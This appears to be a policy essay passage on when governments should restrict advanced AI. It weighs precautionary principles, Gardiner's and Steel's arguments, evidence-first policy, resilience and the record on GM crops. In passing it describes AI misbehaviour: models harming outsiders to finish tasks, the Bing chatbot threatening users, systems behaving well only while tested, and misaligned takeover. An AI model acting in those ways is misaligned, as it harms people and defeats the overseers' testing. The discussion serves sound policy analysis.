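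Another objection is that keeping the option open helps only if later decision makers use it well, and they may be cruel, careless or controlled by a few companies. Suppose the test in the worked example is perfect, but later ministers might do the opposite of what it supports, rejecting a benign system and releasing a harmful one. If the chance of that is above about 39%, releasing the system now, untested, is better. If they would instead ignore the result and release the system regardless, the chance would have to be above about 87% for releasing it now to be better.

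Later people might also put off a decision forever. Bostrom compares them to a swimmer who keeps deciding not to enter the cold water just yet. Even if nobody is inconsistent in this way, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades, after which a new group will have its own reasons for delay.

But today's ministers can choose badly too. They probably know less about AI than their successors will, and some answer to companies that profit from speed. The objection therefore justifies a hurried decision only if there is reason to think that later decision makers will be so much worse that the new evidence won't make up for it. Where that seems likely, the government can strengthen the institutions that will make the choice, for example by protecting elections, keeping the test results public and preventing any one company or office from controlling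 the most capable systems.

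## Decide when to restrict AI before harm is proven

If a government waits for proof of harm before restricting AI, the proof may be a catastrophe, but if it acts without proof, it may give up large benefits to prevent something that was never going to happen. Environmental regulators have argued about this choice for half a century, mostly in terms of the precautionary principle, the idea that a lack of full proof is no reason to delay preventing serious harm. Advisers who appeal to the principle and those who dismiss it often have different versions of it in mind.

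### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The most widely quoted version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It bars governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". It does not settle what they should do, so a cabinet could accept it and still choose "proceed" for another reason, such as the benefits to patients.

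In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stronger version of the precautionary principle. They dropped the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, and they placed the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For AI, developers would have to show that a system was safe before the government let them build it. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, points out that the effect of such a rule depends on what they must show. A developer can show that a system behaved well in 300 test runs, but nobody can show that it will never harm anyone, so a government that demanded such proof would in effect have chosen "halt".

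Other versions of the precautionary principle apply only to catastrophe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one with eight conditions, proposed by the philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols. Under a rule like hers, ordinary regulation would still cover bad medical advice from a chatbot, while a takeover by a misaligned AI would call for special precautions.

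The remedies differ as well. Sunstein describes four versions that the lawyer Richard Stewart distinguished, and each would lead to a different AI policy.

| Stewart's version | What it requires | What it could mean for the next AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about a substantial harm does not rule out regulation | The government may set conditions without proof of harm |
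| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers stop well short of the scale at which they expect dangerous abilities |
| Best available technology | Use the best safeguards, unless the risk is negligible | Every developer adopts the strongest containment that any of them uses |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless its supporters show that the risk is negligible | "Halt" |

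Only the last of these leads to a halt, so "we should be cautious" is not yet an argument for one.

### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for cases in which strong precaution is clearly reasonable. He imagines a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you had no idea of the odds, it would be foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. This is maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Drawing on John Rawls, Gardiner argued in 2006 that it makes sense when four conditions hold:

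- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes;
- the people deciding care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they would reject could lead to unacceptable outcomes;
- the threats are realistic.

Advanced AI meets the condition about probabilities better than most problems do. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein argues that regulators are rarely so ignorant of the odds, and can often say, for instance, that a risk is between 1% and 5%. But he gives the chance of horrific harm from AI over the next 50 years as an example of a question that nobody has a sound basis for answering. The estimates in earlier sections differ by as much as a factor of 50, and the different periods they cover can't explain all of that difference.

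A misaligned takeover is clearly unacceptable, but a halt might not prevent one. One of Gardiner's conditions, as Daniel Steel summarizes them in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), is that the precaution must be sure to avoid the catastrophe. A halt in one country does not meet this condition, because developers abroad could carry on and still cause a takeover.

The condition about gains is the most disputed. With the scores used earlier, a halt guarantees 40 points, while proceeding could bring 90 or 100. Ministers who chose a halt on Gardiner's grounds would have to care little about the extra 50 or 60 points, which stand for benefits such as new medicines and cheaper services. Sunstein thinks eliminating the worst AI scenarios would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

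Supporters of a halt can reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them, as the economist Jonathan Aldred has argued about precaution in general. They can also say that a halt only postpones the benefits. Jones's model of extinction risk supports them on wealth but not on longer lives. A minister can plausibly claim to care little about the country becoming several times richer, but would find it harder to tell a cancer patient that a treatment matters little.

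Steel also objects more broadly that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many rules would recommend precaution, which gives little guidance when the conditions don't hold. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution. The decision is hard for AI because caution could require large sacrifices.

Sunstein is less opposed to precaution than his reputation suggests. In *Maximin* (2020) he called maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because a society that paid to remove every possible catastrophe might have nothing left to spend on far more likely dangers. But he accepts it where the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it costs fairly little. He also concludes, with AI among his examples, that strong protective measures are reasonable when a catastrophe is possible,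 its odds are unknown and it would be unwise to wait and learn. Such measures could be either strict conditions or a halt.

### Does precaution forbid every option?

Sunstein's best-known objection, from 2003, is to the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option carries such a risk. In the running case, the principle would forbid all three options, because "proceed" could end in a takeover, "halt" could leave patients without treatments and the country without defences against other people's AI, and "allow on conditions" could create false confidence in the audits.

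Sunstein argues that people overlook this because they focus on one danger at a time. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, assume that nature is kinder than technology, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. The comparisons advisers use for AI can narrow their view in the same way.

Some defenders of precaution respond by requiring a minimum amount of evidence. Steel thinks this is not enough, because the harm that a precaution might cause can meet the same requirement. Others would consider only the danger that the precaution is meant to prevent, like a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to prevent infection without considering that they can promote resistant bacteria. Steel sees no good reason to ignore such side effects.

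His own answer begins with the three parts of any precautionary argument: a harm, a level of evidence and a remedy. These must fit together, a requirement he calls proportionality and divides into two tests. Consistency requires that the reasoning that justifies a precaution not also count against it. Efficiency requires choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass the first test. To apply these tests, a government first sets a safety target, then looks for the lowest standard of evidence at which the principle's recommendations are consistent.

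Suppose the target is that people can always correct or stop AI systems. If the government forbade every option that might miss this target, it would have to forbid a halt too, since a halt might let careless developers abroad take the lead. The government therefore has to require stronger evidence before forbidding an option, such as tests showing at least an early form of the danger in existing systems. Under this standard, the evidence would count against proceeding, because in July 2026 models harmed outsiders to finish their tasks.

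Evidence that an AI system is too dangerous to build could also count against a domestic halt, depending on what foreign developers do. If they slow down as well, the evidence does not count against the halt. If they carry on and are less careful, it could, because the system would be at least as dangerous in their hands and the halt would have helped them get ahead. A country whose developers are far behind the leaders avoids this problem, but its halt would also do little to reduce the danger.

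A halt that passes the consistency test still has to pass the efficiency test. Suppose ministers insist on at least 35 points in every future. The original conditions fail, because they score 30 in a takeover. A halt passes if enough developers abroad follow it to keep its takeover score at 35 or above. The stricter conditions, under which developers stop for an outside check after each step of training, also pass, with a lowest score of 42. They score 70 and 80 in the two good futures, where a halt scores 40. The stricter conditions are therefore the better choice under the efficiency test, unless the ministers have good reason to doubt that the checks would work.

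Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that precautionary decision rules conflict with reasonable requirements of rational choice. The worry is that someone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe must give up any benefit, however large, for any reduction in risk, however small. Defenders objected that Peterson's argument assumes a complete list of outcomes and some knowledge of how likely they are, which people who appeal to precaution usually lack. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* replies that his results can be extended to cases without that knowledge, and to outcomes that people cannot compare. Peterson's argument is a good reason not to let precaution override everything else, but it is a weaker objection to Steel's more basic idea that governments should avoid decision methods that turn uncertainty into endless delay.

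### How realistic a threat has to be

Few people think a government should act against every disaster someone can imagine. Hopster lists several names that philosophers have given to the minimum standard a possible disaster must meet before it justifies action, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Philosophers agree more readily that there should be a standard than on where to set it.

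The philosopher David Resnik considers a threat plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, which can rest on analogy, precedent or explanatory power. An analogy that passes Bartha's test can therefore be a good reason to investigate, but it is a poor reason for a halt because someone can always find an analogy that suggests the opposite, such as comparing AI to a puppy instead of a tiger cub.

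Sunstein suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify more research, stronger evidence making the risk public, and still stronger evidence controls. For decades, almost all the support for the idea that AI systems would act against people came from comparisons and theory, which justified research on this scale. The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence and justify controls on what the models can access. They are not evidence that the models have lasting hostile goals.

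This scale is harder to apply to dangers that give little warning. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Even if every launch had carried a one in ten chance of disaster, there would have been a 39% chance of nine successes in a row. An AI system that behaved badly only when it expected to succeed could also have a spotless record. For such dangers, the government has to act on weaker evidence, but it should also search harder for early signs.

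### Should evidence come first?

In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and argued that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a similar position that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They wanted risks to meet a high standard of evidence before governments committed heavily to a policy. The best argument for this is that such commitments are hard to undo. A law that targets the wrong danger can occupy regulators for years and make it harder to pass a better one.

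Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but they think that demanding it before restricting AI can make it harder to get. The companies that a law would restrict hold much of the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also commonly advise companies not to write about dangers in emails, because an opponent could use those emails in court. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and many academic researchers have taken money from the technology industry.

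Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a rule requiring nutrition facts on labels is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing information. They propose 15 aims for such rules, including registration of the most advanced systems, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025, the European Union had at least partly adopted 14 of the 15, while Britain had adopted one.

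Their historical argument is weaker. They compare calls for more evidence on AI with those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation, and invite readers to guess which quotation came from which debate. The quotations do sound alike, but by 1965 researchers already had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and nobody has comparable evidence of an AI takeover. The comparison fits better where companies withhold information about incidents.

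California's next law suggests that the two sides can agree on process rules. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In the running case, registration, incident reports and audits could likewise begin at once, while an order to stop training could wait for the result of a test, such as the trigger based on planted faults.

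The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", a term it kept in its second edition in February 2026. AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may adopt ineffective or harmful measures, while those that wait may leave people exposed. Process rules ease the dilemma but do not remove it, because an incident report can come only after an incident.

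### Restricting AI or preparing for it

Narayanan and Kapoor would spend less effort on restricting access to AI and more on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from failures. They oppose acting on speculative estimates of risk because, as they wrote in *AI Snake Oil* (2024), there is no past data to check them against. In *AI as Normal Technology* they add that restrictions are brittle. If only a few companies may hold powerful models, everyone's safety depends on those companies, and a single leak or theft can defeat the policy. Defences such as better software security and early detection of epidemics work whether or not the attacker used AI, and they do not concentrate power in a few companies.

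The case for resilience is strongest for misuse and for accidents that people can recover from. Resilience also suits gradual fading, since hospitals that practise working without AI keep the ability to do so. The case is weakest for a misaligned takeover, because by definition nobody could recover from one. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that such a takeover is unlikely and that defences in many places would make it harder. But if they are wrong about the likelihood, resilience alone would not be enough. The government can both restrict AI and build resilience. Where money is short, it can restrict the few things that could cause irreversible harm and rely on resilience for the rest.

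Sarma and colleagues warn that it is easier to see when a government has prepared too little than when it has prepared too much. If it fails to prepare and disaster follows, everyone will see what went wrong, but the harm from premature rules is slow and spread across many people. Such rules might weaken defensive uses of existing AI tools, or make it harder to publish open models and so leave power with a few laboratories.

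They still accept the argument for security testing, which is that governments should plan for the earlier plausible dates for dangerous abilities because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building a testing programme too soon. The same reasoning does not automatically justify a halt, since an unnecessary one could delay medical progress by years.

### What people have asked for

Three public documents show how much the proposed restrictions vary.

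| Document | Who backed it | What they asked for or promised | When it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Scientists including Hinton and Bengio, with politicians, religious leaders and celebrities | A ban on developing superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that people can develop it safely and controllably, and strong public support |
| Scientists' letter, October 2026 | About 400 scientists, again including Hinton and Bengio | An international body to set containment standards for models that can hack, and to record failures | No end date: the standards would be permanent |
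| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | No deadlines |

The 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute is a strong precautionary demand because it puts the burden of proof on those who want to build superintelligence. Its supporters can argue that people should not have to accept such a danger without being asked. But researchers disagree so widely about AI that they might never reach a broad consensus, and a ban that lasts until they do could become permanent by accident. The statement covers only superintelligence, so the government would still have to decide whether the next generation of systems comes close enough to count.

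The scientists' letter, which Constantin reports, asks for less, and the hacking incidents disclosed that July give it firmer evidence. Its request to record failures is the kind of process rule Casper and colleagues want.

The signatories of the Paris Call promise the least. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that the call sets no common risk limits and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The words "where appropriate" could also let a company decide that a test is not appropriate. The shared alerts may be more useful, because governments need to know about incidents before they can respond.

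### The record on genetically modified crops

Critics of precaution often point to genetically modified crops. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new ones, in effect a moratorium, while American farmers planted them widely. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that Europe had unduly delayed approvals. In 2010 the European Commission reviewed 130 research projects and found genetically modified crops no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies reached a similar conclusion about food safety in 2016. However, they described weeds that had evolved resistance to herbicides as a major problem for farmers.

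Europe could wait because it had plenty of food, but the delay was harder on poorer countries. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim (2014) reviewed 147 studies and found that modified crops had, on average, raised yields by 22% and cut pesticide use by 37%, and that yields had risen more in developing countries. In 2002 Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during a severe shortage. Sunstein adds that European farmers had a commercial reason to support precaution, because it kept out American competitors. Gardiner once used genetically modified crops as an example of a threat that met his conditions, but Sunstein thinks the example now looks badly out of date.

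Nobody had the crops' safety record in 1998, so it does not show that the early caution was foolish. The more serious fault was that European governments had not agreed what evidence would end the moratorium, so good results could not end it. A halt to AI "until it is safe" would also leave that evidence undefined.

But AI differs from maize in ways that weaken the comparison. Europeans could learn from fields in Iowa at little risk to themselves, but a misaligned AI takeover in another country would endanger them too. An AI system may also behave differently during tests, so years of good results are weaker evidence of safety for AI than for a crop.

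Defenders of precaution cite cases such as asbestos, where governments ignored early warnings for decades. Steel examined cases that critics cite as excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, easily reversed steps, such as putting a warning label on products containing saccharin. He concludes that regulators more often act too late than too early. This is a reason to take early warnings about AI seriously, but we can't use it to tell which warnings are correct.

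### Questions to ask about a restriction

Before it restricts AI, the government can ask:

1. Which harm is the restriction supposed to prevent, and how would anyone know that it had worked?
2. What evidence for the threat would remain if nobody could mention germs, tigers or aliens?
3. Would the same standard of evidence also count against the restriction?
4. Could a less costly measure meet the same safety target?
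5. Who would lose the benefits, and have they had a say?
6. Would the government treat another technology the same way on similar evidence?
7. What will researchers find out while the restriction is in force?
8. What result would end it, and who would decide?

An order to stop all AI training until the technology is safe would fail several of these questions, because it specifies no particular harm and no result that would end it. A six-month stop on training above a stated scale could pass if ministers explained in the order why the stricter conditions would not be enough and listed the tests to run during the stop, and if the order expired unless they published their reasons for renewing it.
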